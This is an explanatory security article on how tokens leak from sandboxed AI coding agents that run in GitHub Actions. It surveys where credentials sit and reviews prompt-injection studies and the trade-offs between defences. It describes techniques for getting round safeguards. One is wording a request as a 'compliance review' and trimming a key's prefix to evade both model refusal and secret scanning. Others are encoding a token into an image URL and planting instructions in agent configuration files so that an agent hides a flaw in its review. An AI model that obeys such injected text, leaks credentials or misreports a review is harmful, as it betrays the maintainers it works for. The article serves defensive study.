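# Credential theft from sandboxed AI agents that call GitHub and language-model APIs

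## Why a sandbox does not protect the tokens inside it

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. The model only takes in and produces text, so a program called the harness runs the tools for it. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, typically a shell, a file reader and some way to make web requests. When the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Software teams use such agents on GitHub, the code-hosting service, to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write code. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, gathered 13,392 automated workflows of this kind from 10,792 repositories.

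A harness provides no isolation of its own, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). Teams therefore often run the agent in a sandbox, which is a container, virtual machine or restricted process that limits which files the agent's code can open and which network addresses it can reach. The sandbox should contain the damage if the agent deletes the wrong directory or runs a malicious program.

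The agent also needs tokens, which are secret strings that other services accept as proof that it has permission to use those services. The usual kind is a bearer token, and a copy of one works as well as the original. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use just as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key.

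A sandbox restricts what the agent can reach outside it, but the agent's tools must be able to read a token inside it to use it. Replacing a container with a virtual machine makes escape harder, but an attacker can steal the token without escaping. The agent, or another program running beside it, can read the token and send it out in a message, using only access the sandbox already permits. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, therefore suggests that high-security deployments keep credentials outside the boundary that contains the agent.

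In an early case, an agent leaked a token even though its container worked as intended. In March 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red reported a flaw to the makers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that kept a GitHub token inside its container. The blog's post *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes how text on a web page led the agent to encode the token and write it into the address of an image. When the chat window loaded the image, the request sent the token to an attacker's server. The model had refused more direct versions of the request but complied with a reworded one. OpenHands masked secrets that it recognised in the output, but encoding the token bypassed the mask. The failure was in the chat window, which loaded images from any domain, and the blog proposed restricting it to trusted ones.

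### A reviewer of strangers' pull requests

An agent might review pull requests, or proposed changes, for a public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the project. Each new pull request starts a job in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, on a machine called a runner. On the runner, the agent reads the title, description and changed files, then posts a review.

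It holds two tokens. One is the GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub creates for each job and restricts to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. In this example, it can read the code and write to pull requests. The other is a model API key, which is used to authorise and bill calls to the language-model provider. The maintainer has saved it in the repository's secrets.

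This agent would not work under GitHub's ordinary settings. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that a job started by the standard `pull_request` event from a fork gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets, because the stranger controls the workflow file that the job runs. The reviewer would have no key to call its model and no permission to post. So the maintainer uses a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which takes the workflow file from the project's default branch and gives the job the secrets and a token with write access.

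GitHub regards that arrangement as safe as long as the job treats the fork's code as data and never executes it. This condition is much less clear for an agent than for conventional software, because what an agent reads can change its behaviour. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub announced that from December 2 it would block the event in public repositories unless the maintainers' policy allows it. The maintainer in this example has written such a policy. Other events that start jobs with access to secrets, such as a new comment on an issue, carry a similar risk if the job fetches and runs a stranger's code.

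The maintainer has also set up an egress filter, a control on outgoing connections, that lets the sandbox connect only to GitHub and the model provider. The agent therefore cannot connect to an attacker's server. But the maintainer cannot block GitHub or the model provider, because the agent needs GitHub to fetch the change and post its review, and every step it takes is a call to the model. Both services receive text from the agent, and GitHub makes some of that text public. Anthropic notes in its deployment guide that the agent can send data to any domain the filter allows.

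### How a stranger steers the agent

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this happens because the maintainer's instructions and a stranger's pull request reach the model as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably rank them by source. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of what a user typed into a form. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. A maintainer might dismiss a jailbreak as an embarrassment for the vendor, but a prompt injection makes the maintainer's own agent act against the maintainer's interests.

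GitHub's pages hide some of the raw text, such as HTML comments, but an agent usually receives all of it. A maintainer can therefore review a pull request and find nothing wrong, even though it contains a hidden paragraph addressed to the agent.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own triage, review or automation agent, and about one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's workflow first. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none.

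Those figures are only partly reassuring, because the search covered hidden text in descriptions and comments. It would have missed an instruction in plain view or one inside the changed files, which a reviewing agent must also read. A replay also tests a fixed text, while a determined attacker can keep revising it. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers revise their attempts against 12 published defences for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports for the majority of them gave attack success rates near zero. In a contest with a $20,000 prize, human attackers beat all 12.

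Attempts are rare so far, but the weakness is common. Wang and colleagues ran an automated analysis over their workflows and confirmed 496 flaws through which an outsider's text could steer an agent or a script that acts on its output. Of the 1,033 ready-made AI components they examined, only 21 offered an explicit control over who may trigger them. A maintainer who relies on the model to refuse an outsider's instructions has no guarantee that it will.

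An attacker can sometimes steal the tokens without manipulating the model. If the job runs tests or build scripts from the attacker's fork, that code runs alongside the agent and can look for the tokens directly.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Under the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb Willison published in June 2025, an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

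The review agent reads content written by strangers, posts its reviews publicly, and has access to private data. Because the repository is public, that private data is the tokens rather than the code. Moving the tokens out of the sandbox would therefore remove nearly everything worth stealing from it, which makes this case easier to fix than most. In a private repository, an attacker could still steal the source code.

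Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without a human's approval or some other reliable check. The main addition to the trifecta is "changes state", which extends it to cover harm done by acting as well as by leaking.

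The reviewer fails this test too, and Meta's examples suggest the drawbacks of each fix. Meta's hypothetical internal coding agent avoids A by filtering everything it reads by author. A reviewer built that way could read only the team's own pull requests, which defeats its purpose. Meta's travel assistant restricts C by requiring a person to confirm each booking and barring the agent from visiting web addresses it composed itself. Restricting C for the reviewer would mean that a maintainer approves each review before it appears. That helps only if the approval covers every request that leaves the sandbox, because an agent with a shell and a GITHUB_TOKEN can write to GitHub without the official "post review" tool. Meta also concedes that people sometimes click through a warning blindly.

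That leaves B as the property to remove. Meta's web-research agent does this by running a browser with no saved logins, and the equivalent here is a sandbox with no tokens in it. But B covers access to sensitive systems, which an agent can have without possessing the token. If a program outside the sandbox adds the token to the agent's requests, the agent has no token to leak but can still do whatever that program allows. A reviewer set up this way largely avoids the trifecta but may still fail the Rule of Two.

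Willison at first welcomed Meta's rule as a neat solution to the trifecta's narrowness, then found a gap in it. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change state (C) as safe. In a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, the reviewer could hold no secrets and still post a review that calls a dangerous change harmless. "Safe" is therefore too strong a word, although Meta does say that its rule aims to prevent the most severe consequences and does not replace giving an agent the least privilege it needs.

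### Stealing a token and misusing it in place

An attacker who has hijacked the agent can copy the token out of the place where it is meant to stay (exfiltration). The attacker can also leave the token there and have the agent use its access for the attacker's purposes (misuse in place).

In June 2026, Microsoft reported that it had got Claude Code's GitHub Action, the version of Anthropic's agent that runs in GitHub Actions, to reveal its model API key in a laboratory test. Anthropic had put the agent's shell in a sandbox and removed secrets from the shell's environment. But the file-reading tool ran in the harness's own process, where the key was still present. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026 by blocking that tool from reading the system files that exposed the key.

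The misuse was a real attack attempt in a public repository, a copy of a large documentation project where Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing. An agent there handled new issues and could search files, read them and open pull requests. A stranger filed an issue that looked like a feature request. The agent found the right page, added concealed malicious code and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the site would have sent its visitors' session tokens to the attacker. The agent's own credential never left the sandbox, and every step used the agent's tools as designed.

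Token theft and misuse within the sandbox call for different defences. A thief can use a stolen token from their own machine, where the sandbox and egress filter have no effect, until the token expires or someone revokes it. The token also carries every permission its issuer attached to it, including those the agent's tools never use. Short token lifetimes help against theft, as does keeping the token out of the sandbox. Both measures do little against misuse within the sandbox, which can be over within minutes and needs only the access the agent already has. Limits on what the agent may do are more useful there. OpenAI, for instance, describes a coding agent that can propose a fix but cannot merge it. It also observes that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions the agent's owner has authorised.

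A theft from the reviewer goes through four stages:

1. The token is stored where the agent's tools, or code running beside them, can read it.
2. The agent is turned, usually by a stranger's text.
3. The token leaves, and with this egress filter it has to go by way of GitHub or the model provider.
4. The thief uses it.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. With only the second, an attacker can still work from inside the sandbox and misuse whatever access the agent has at that moment.

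## Where tokens sit inside the sandbox

The workflow passes the review agent's model API key to the harness as an environment variable, and the step that downloads the code saves the GITHUB_TOKEN in the sandbox so that Git can use it. Copies of these tokens can spread to other files, logs and the agent's conversation with the model. Some of these copies are readable only by programs running under the same user account, but anyone with a GitHub account can read others.

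### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. GitHub Actions jobs usually get their secrets this way, so the maintainer doesn't have to write them into a file. Microsoft notes that a runner may also receive cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and API keys for other services, depending on the workflow. According to the security firm GMO Flatt Security, Anthropic's workflow for sorting new issues passed the GITHUB_TOKEN to its agent as an environment variable.

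A program normally passes a copy of its whole environment to any program it starts. If the harness has the model API key in its environment and starts a shell, the shell receives the key, and so do the tests, build scripts and package installers that the shell runs. None of them needs it, because only the harness calls the model.

A harness can remove secrets from the environment before it starts the shell, but the shell may still be able to read the harness's own copy. For each running process, Linux provides a file in the /proc directory that contains the environment the process started with. By default, a program can read this file for other processes under the same user account, and an administrator can read it for all processes. The shell can therefore find the key in the harness's file unless the sandbox hides the harness from it. Deleting the variable inside the running harness doesn't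 reliably prevent this, because the file usually still shows the starting values.

Separate user accounts would help on many machines, but on GitHub's own Linux runners the job's user can take administrator rights without a password. If the job runs a stranger's code directly on the runner, that code can read every process.

Programs sometimes read these files in normal use. In *Watching what AI coding agents actually do*, Dan describes recordings that the vendor grith made of coding agents on a Linux machine. While making a small edit to one file, Claude Code tried to open the environment files of 752 processes, and 256 of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI's Codex made no such attempts. Claude Code's program could therefore read the environments of about a third of the processes it tried, but this is not evidence that a secret reached the model, since a harness may inspect other processes for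 its own housekeeping.

### A protected shell and an unprotected file reader

The flaw that Microsoft published in June 2026 bypassed defences against both kinds of reading, because those defences covered only the shell. When a maintainer let Claude Code's GitHub Action respond to people without write access to the repository, the Action automatically scrubbed the shell's environment. It also supported running the shell inside Bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts what other programs can see of the system. A shell command that looked for the model API key would not have found it.

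The file-reading tool ran inside the harness, so using it did not start a new program that the Action could scrub of secrets or sandbox. When the agent used the tool to open the current process's environment file, Linux returned the harness's environment variables, including the key.

Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the Action from a test runner for an hour without seeing its code, which produced nothing useful. They found the gap after they gave the model the Action's code and the obfuscated code of the underlying software kit, and directed the analysis themselves.

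To prove that an outsider could exploit it, they wrote an injected instruction that could be placed in an issue or comment. The attack still had to get past two safeguards. Claude was likely to refuse to print anything it recognised as a credential, and Anthropic's keys begin with a recognisable prefix. GitHub's secret scanner also redacts known credential formats from places such as logs, issues and pull requests.

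Both safeguards failed when the instruction presented the task as a compliance review and told the model to leave off the first few characters of the key. Without this prefix, the value no longer looked like a key to the model or matched the format the scanner was searching for. The prefix is standard, so a thief could put it back. OpenHands' mask had failed in much the same way when its agent encoded the GitHub token, because a filter that recognises a secret by its form is weak against a model that can rewrite it.

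Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026 through HackerOne, a service for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code version 2.1.128.

That fix closes the route Microsoft used, but it works by blocking a list of files under /proc. If the key stays in the harness's environment, a new tool that runs inside the harness, or a sensitive file missing from the list, could expose it again. Microsoft points out that if the file reader had run in the same restricted process as the shell, the environment it read would not have contained the key.

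Every tool therefore has to be behind the same boundary, including the shell, the file reader, search tools, web requests and any MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A maintainer cannot tell from a tool's name whether it is behind the boundary, because two tools that both read files may run in different processes with different access. The maintainer has to find out which process runs each tool's operations and what that process can read.

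Vendors also have trouble with such boundaries. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that a single GitHub issue from an outsider could start an attack that led to credential theft or let the attacker run code. Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, under default configurations. It chose these vendors because they could be expected to understand how agents work. Maintainers who copy a vendor's example workflow may therefore expose the harness's secrets to the agent's tools.

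### Git configuration and login files

Scrubbing does not remove a token that a program has saved to disk. Most workflows begin with GitHub's standard checkout step, which downloads the repository onto the runner. By default, this step also saves the GITHUB_TOKEN so that later Git commands in the job can use it. Through version 5, the step wrote the token into the repository's Git configuration, in the same folder as the code. Version 6, released in late 2025, puts it in a file in the runner's temporary directory and leaves a pointer in the Git configuration. In both cases the step only encodes the token, so any program that can read the file can decode it.

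The older arrangement is a poor fit for a review agent because the agent's file reader needs access to the folder that contains the token. A maintainer could keep the GITHUB_TOKEN out of the agent's environment and still leave a copy beside the code. The newer arrangement is safer if the sandbox exposes only the code folder, but it makes little difference if the agent works directly on the runner.

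The maintainer can turn off credential saving with one setting, which has little effect on the reviewing agent. Git can fetch from a public repository without a token, and the agent posts its review through GitHub's API, which does not use Git's saved credentials. The agent still needs a token to post, so the setting removes only the saved copy.

Command-line tools also store copies of tokens. When a developer logs in with GitHub's command-line tool, it saves the token in the operating system's credential store if it can, and otherwise in a plain-text file in the home directory. Containers often have no credential store, so the token goes in the file. Cloud providers' tools, package managers and coding agents also store login credentials in files. File permissions usually stop other users from reading these files, but they don't stop an agent that runs as the user who owns them.

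The reviewer starts on a fresh machine, so it has login files only if an earlier step in the job created them. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop, or gives a container access to their home directory, may expose every login they have saved. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as ambient authority, where an add-on inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it and nobody approves its use of each credential.

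### Project files that contain keys

Many projects also have a .env file, which lists settings for running the software and often includes passwords and API keys. Developers usually tell Git to ignore this file, so the reviewer's fresh copy of the code should not contain one. On a developer's own machine, the file is in the project folder, where any agent working there can read it.

A key in that file can leak without an attacker. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* reports that a security researcher caught xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage. The captured traffic included a decoy API key and a database password from a .env file, both unredacted.

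At the start of every session, a coding agent's harness puts the text of an instruction file into the model's context, so the model receives any key in the file without the agent having to search for it. These files describe a project's conventions, and Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in such files. Teams often commit them so that everyone's agent follows the same conventions, and a fresh checkout on a runner then includes the key too.

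### Saved command approvals

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an approval in a settings file in the project folder. The approval contains either a pattern of commands or the exact command, including any password or token in it.

Lakera, an AI security company, investigated after Kirill Efimov noticed these settings files in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Of roughly 46,500 packages, 428 included the file and 30 exposed live credentials through it, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). About one in 13 of the published files contained a credential.

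In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported a much larger count, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. It found 104,185 copies of the settings file, and 1,122 of them, about 1.1%, held at least one secret, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 different secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the other 1,160 were in the files' Git history, in settings that teams share and in saved conversations with agents.

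The risk grows as approvals accumulate. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Among the 16 coding agents that Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command in a project file by default.

Apiiro, which sells security products, did not test whether the credentials worked. It counted a value as a secret if the value matched a known key format, or was a password or token beside the address of a public server. In both cases, an AI reviewer had to agree. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. Database passwords were the largest group, with 379 of the 1,379 secrets in current files. Only 42 were tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm, so the count is better evidence about credentials in general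 than about GitHub tokens.

When Claude Code first creates the file in a repository, it adds the file to the user's personal Git ignore list to keep it out of Git. That list stays on one computer and has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that people had created and committed the public copies by hand, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

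Apiiro's data fit that account poorly. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests that Claude often took part, though a person may have told it to commit everything in the folder. Cherny also acknowledged that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved approvals, and said his team was looking at ways to prevent the leaks.

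Deleting the file leaves older versions in the Git history and in forks. Apiiro found 734 secrets that survived only in older versions, and 211 forks that carried the same secrets as the originals. It advises replacing every credential the file has ever held, and only then cleaning up.

This file is a minor risk for the reviewer. Nobody approves commands during a GitHub Actions job, and a secret that someone has committed to a public repository is already available to everyone. The danger is greater in a private repository or on a developer's machine, where an attacker who steers the agent could obtain passwords for databases and servers unrelated to its task.

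### Logs and the model's context

Developers often print values while debugging. In conventional software, the output goes to a screen or a log, but an agent's harness also passes it to the model. A line that prints a token therefore copies the token into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next reply.

Chen and colleagues measured how often credentials leak through agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, then ran the candidates in sandboxes with mock credentials while monitoring network traffic. Three reviewers classified the results and confirmed 1,708 leakage issues in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. The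 leaks were due to carelessness in 437 of those skills and malicious in the other 83.

Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerabilities (73.5%). That total excludes 337 of the 1,708 issues. Debug logging accounted for about 59% of all 1,708, which still makes it the largest cause by far. Once a script has printed a credential, a user or anyone else who can get text to the agent can ask the model for it.

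Chen and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the leaked credentials were immediately exploitable, though this figure counts skills (466 of 520) rather than credentials. Because the tests used mock credentials, the figure mainly measures how often a leak works when someone uses the skill. It is weaker evidence of how many real accounts a thief could open. In 92.5% of cases, the leak occurred during routine use and required no special privileges.

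GitHub Actions masks the exact values of the secrets it knows about when they appear in a job's log, which matters for the reviewer because anyone with a GitHub account can read the logs of a public repository. The mask does not change the text that the harness passes to the model inside the job, and it can miss a secret that the model has altered, as the shortened key in Microsoft's test shows. Claude Code's GitHub Action writes the agent's full output to the log only if the maintainer turns on a setting. Leaving that setting off keeps much of what the agent reads out of public view.

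Once a token is in the model's context, file permissions and scrubbing no longer protect it. The model provider typically receives it again with every later call. The harness may also save the conversation to disk, which is how secrets could end up in the transcripts that Apiiro found. The model can also copy the token into anything it writes, including a review.

Neither of the reviewer's tokens needs to be in the sandbox. The harness attaches the model API key to its requests without showing it to the model. A tool can attach the GITHUB_TOKEN in the same way when it posts the review, because the model needs only the result.

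## How an agent comes to leak a token

An agent may leak a token because it follows instructions in an outsider's text, but there are three other causes. Hostile input can make a program running alongside the agent execute an attacker's commands, even if the model would refuse them. An attacker can trick the agent's user into giving it a harmful task. The agent can also pick up a credential that nobody gave it, because it needs one to finish its work. Training a model to refuse outsiders' instructions does little to prevent these three.

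### Pull-request text and configuration files

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection on real GitHub workflows, whereas researchers often use simulated tools. For each run, the researchers' software created a new public repository, installed a workflow and opened a malicious pull request or issue. GitHub Actions then ran the agent as it would for any project, and the researchers checked whether the attack had worked. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times per model.

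Five of the attacks were designed to steal a token, and four to get a flawed change past the review. In another, the attacker asked the agent to list the owner's private repositories, and the last ran up the owner's model bill. At least one high-severity attack worked against every provider's agent, though not with every model.

The attacker could put the instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, as earlier attacks such as "Comment and Control" had done, or in a configuration file added by the pull request. This file was the agent's instruction file, named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the agent. The table counts the attacks that worked by each route, excluding the attack on the bill and the tests of Cline's agent.

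| Model | Pull-request or issue text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

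Six of the nine models resisted every attack in pull-request or issue text, but seven followed the instructions in both configuration files. On GitHub, only GPT-4o mini leaked a token because of something in a pull request's description.

The wording of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. Isbarov and colleagues tested the Gemini agent with the same instruction, to recover its model API key, in either the description or the configuration file. As in Microsoft's test of Claude Code, only the harness's own process still held the key. Each of the three Gemini models leaked the key every time when the instruction was in the configuration file, but in none of its five runs when the instruction was in the description.

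### Why the harness trusts the file

An agent needs to receive and follow a project's real conventions, so the harness presents the configuration file as guidance from the people who run the project. Anthropic's GitHub Action tells the model to always read and follow the file, Google's command-line agent loads it as trusted memory, and OpenAI's searches the project's folders for it.

This works as long as the project's maintainers wrote the file. But if the job downloads an unmerged pull request and starts the agent in that folder, the file may come from the stranger whose code the agent is about to review. The model cannot detect this, because the harness has labelled the text as the maintainer's. An agent that is better at refusing suspicious pull-request descriptions can still be attacked this way.

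The review agent's exposure depends on how it gets the stranger's changes. Under `pull_request_target`, the checkout step downloads the project's own branch by default. If the maintainer sets it to download the fork's version so that the agent can open the changed files, it also downloads the stranger's configuration file. If the agent instead reads the changes as a diff, a list of added and removed lines, the harness loads only the project's own configuration file. The stranger's version then reaches the model as ordinary pull-request text, which most of the tested models resisted.

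The choice of event also limits how far the results apply. Isbarov and colleagues ran the Claude and Codex review workflows on the ordinary `pull_request` event, which does not provide a model API key to pull requests from a stranger's fork. An outsider could repeat those attacks only where the maintainer has made a key available, as the review agent's maintainer has. The researchers switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` for this reason.

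A configuration file can also make an agent miss a flaw in its review, even if no token leaks. In one attack, the pull request added a security module that compared secret values in an unsafe way, and a configuration file included a statement that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude wrote that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only unrelated points. Without the file, Claude caught the flaw. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this attack, because the agent only has to leave the flaw out of its review.

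### What five runs can show

On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs with a given model or failed in all five. Five runs are too few to show that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are immune. An attack that works one time in ten would fail in all five runs about 59% of the time. Using 95% confidence intervals, Isbarov and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 43.4% after five failures and as low as 56.6% after five successes.

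The successes seem more consistent than the failures. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways each and ran every version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the versions in configuration files worked, and all those in pull-request text failed. The two attacks also worked from a configuration file in every run on GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But on Hugging Face, the pull-request text also led to a stolen token in all five runs, although the same text had failed elsewhere. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate outsiders' text from the operator's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

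A stranger can keep opening pull requests on a public repository until a maintainer notices, and repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports results for Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt each one.

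Newer models don't always resist injections better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both configuration files. In July 2026, however, Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, refused every injection Pluto Security tried, including one in a repository's automatically loaded configuration. Pluto Security nonetheless calls this "model behavior, not a control you own" and advises customers to assume that an attack will eventually get through.

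### Why simulated tests miss these attacks

Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether three existing benchmarks would have predicted their live results. They compared 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 had worked on GitHub and 55 had failed. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successes and predicted success for 8 of the 55 failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail.

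Overall agreement with live results is a poor way to judge a benchmark when a security team cares mainly about the few attacks that work. The two benchmarks that found nothing agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because most of the attacks failed.

The benchmarks give wrong results because they don't reproduce the runner. On a real runner, the checkout step has saved a token to disk, so an agent that obeys an instruction to look there finds one. In a simulated shell, the same agent finds nothing, and the benchmark records the attack as a failure. A benchmark can also record a success for an attack that would fail in practice, because the real sandbox blocks a connection or hides a variable that the simulation leaves accessible.

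Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding instructions in the output of a failing test to make an agent that repairs failed builds move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account, but when it came from a stranger's fork, the workflow never started because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for.

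Six of the ten test tasks center on things that exist only on a real runner, so the choice of tasks accounts for part of the gap. None of the benchmarks was designed for this setting. But testing an agent only in simulation leaves out the places where the tokens are.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also ran five ordinary review tasks under each defence to measure any loss of usefulness.

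| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the GITHUB_TOKEN at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
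| No saved token, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three, and trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The checkout setting is the obvious place to start, since it stopped three attacks and had no downside. It doesn't protect the model API key, which the harness holds separately. Restricting the agent's tools, mainly by removing the shell commands that can read files, stopped all the tested thefts of either token, but the agent could no longer do the one review task that needed a shell.

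The three configuration files are all written in Markdown, so removing every Markdown file stops a stranger from supplying one of them, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation changes. The protection may not last, because vendors keep adding kinds of configuration. Google's agent also loads custom commands from files in another format, and Anthropic's GitHub Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these, but a Markdown filter would miss them.

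Accepting only trusted authors stopped every attack in the set because all nine came from outsiders. But like Meta's filter by author, this would defeat the review agent's purpose. GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run from an outsider. This protects the tokens until the maintainer approves the run, after which the agent is as exposed as before.

Removing the agent's permission to merge did not change the number of successful attacks, because each attack had already succeeded by the time the agent posted a misleading review or a token. Removing that permission is still worthwhile because it gives a maintainer the chance to catch a bad change.

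For the review agent, the first three measures together look like the best of these options. Two attacks remained, a misleading pull-request description and an attempt to run up the bill, and neither leaks a token. In the second, a stranger submits a description of the maximum length GitHub allows, 65,536 characters, and asks for a long answer. One such pull request cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. The test included only five ordinary tasks, so the measures' real effect on usefulness could be quite different.

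### From the prompt to an agent or a script

Isbarov and colleagues tested a handful of workflows in depth. Wang and colleagues analyzed all 13,392 workflows in their May 2026 study but did not run them. Their tool, TaintAWI, read the workflow files and traced where an outsider's text could go. It reported 519 flaws, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 496.

The flaws follow two patterns. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the workflow puts an outsider's text into the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the text may influence how the agent uses them. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the text influences the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. Wang and colleagues found 103 cases of prompt-to-agent and 419 of prompt-to-script, with 26 workflows counted in both.

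OpenAI's Codex repository had both flaws in a workflow that labelled new issues. The workflow pasted each issue's title and body into the agent's prompt, then passed the agent's answer to a script that applied the labels. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes how an attacker could combine a prompt injection in that workflow with other weaknesses to work towards tampering with the published Codex package.

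In the prompt-to-script pattern, the model doesn't need any tools. Of the 496 cases, 393 used GitHub's ai-inference component, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text. A model that can only write text can still cause harm, because the script that receives the text may hold a GITHUB_TOKEN, and the text can control what the script does. A maintainer might reasonably overlook this risk.

An official GitHub template for summarising new issues inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command that had access to the GITHUB_TOKEN. A stranger who could influence the summary's punctuation could make the shell treat part of it as a new command. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026 to pass the summary to the shell as data. Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows using the old version, because changing the template doesn't update the copies that projects have already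 made.

Google's example workflow for sorting issues had a less dangerous flaw. Its script checked the labels the model chose but not the issue number, so a stranger's issue could change the labels on someone else's issue. More than 100 workflows used that example or a close variant. Google corrected it after the researchers reported the flaw.

These findings are stronger evidence that bad practice is common than that all 496 cases would let an attacker steal a token. A person judged each case exploitable by reading the workflow's code, but the failed release-label attack shows that a detail of GitHub's behaviour can block an attack that seems workable from the code. Most of the cases, 391, let an outsider influence changes on GitHub such as labels and comments, which is misuse in place rather than theft. The 307 that involved a shell or other tools pose a greater risk to tokens.

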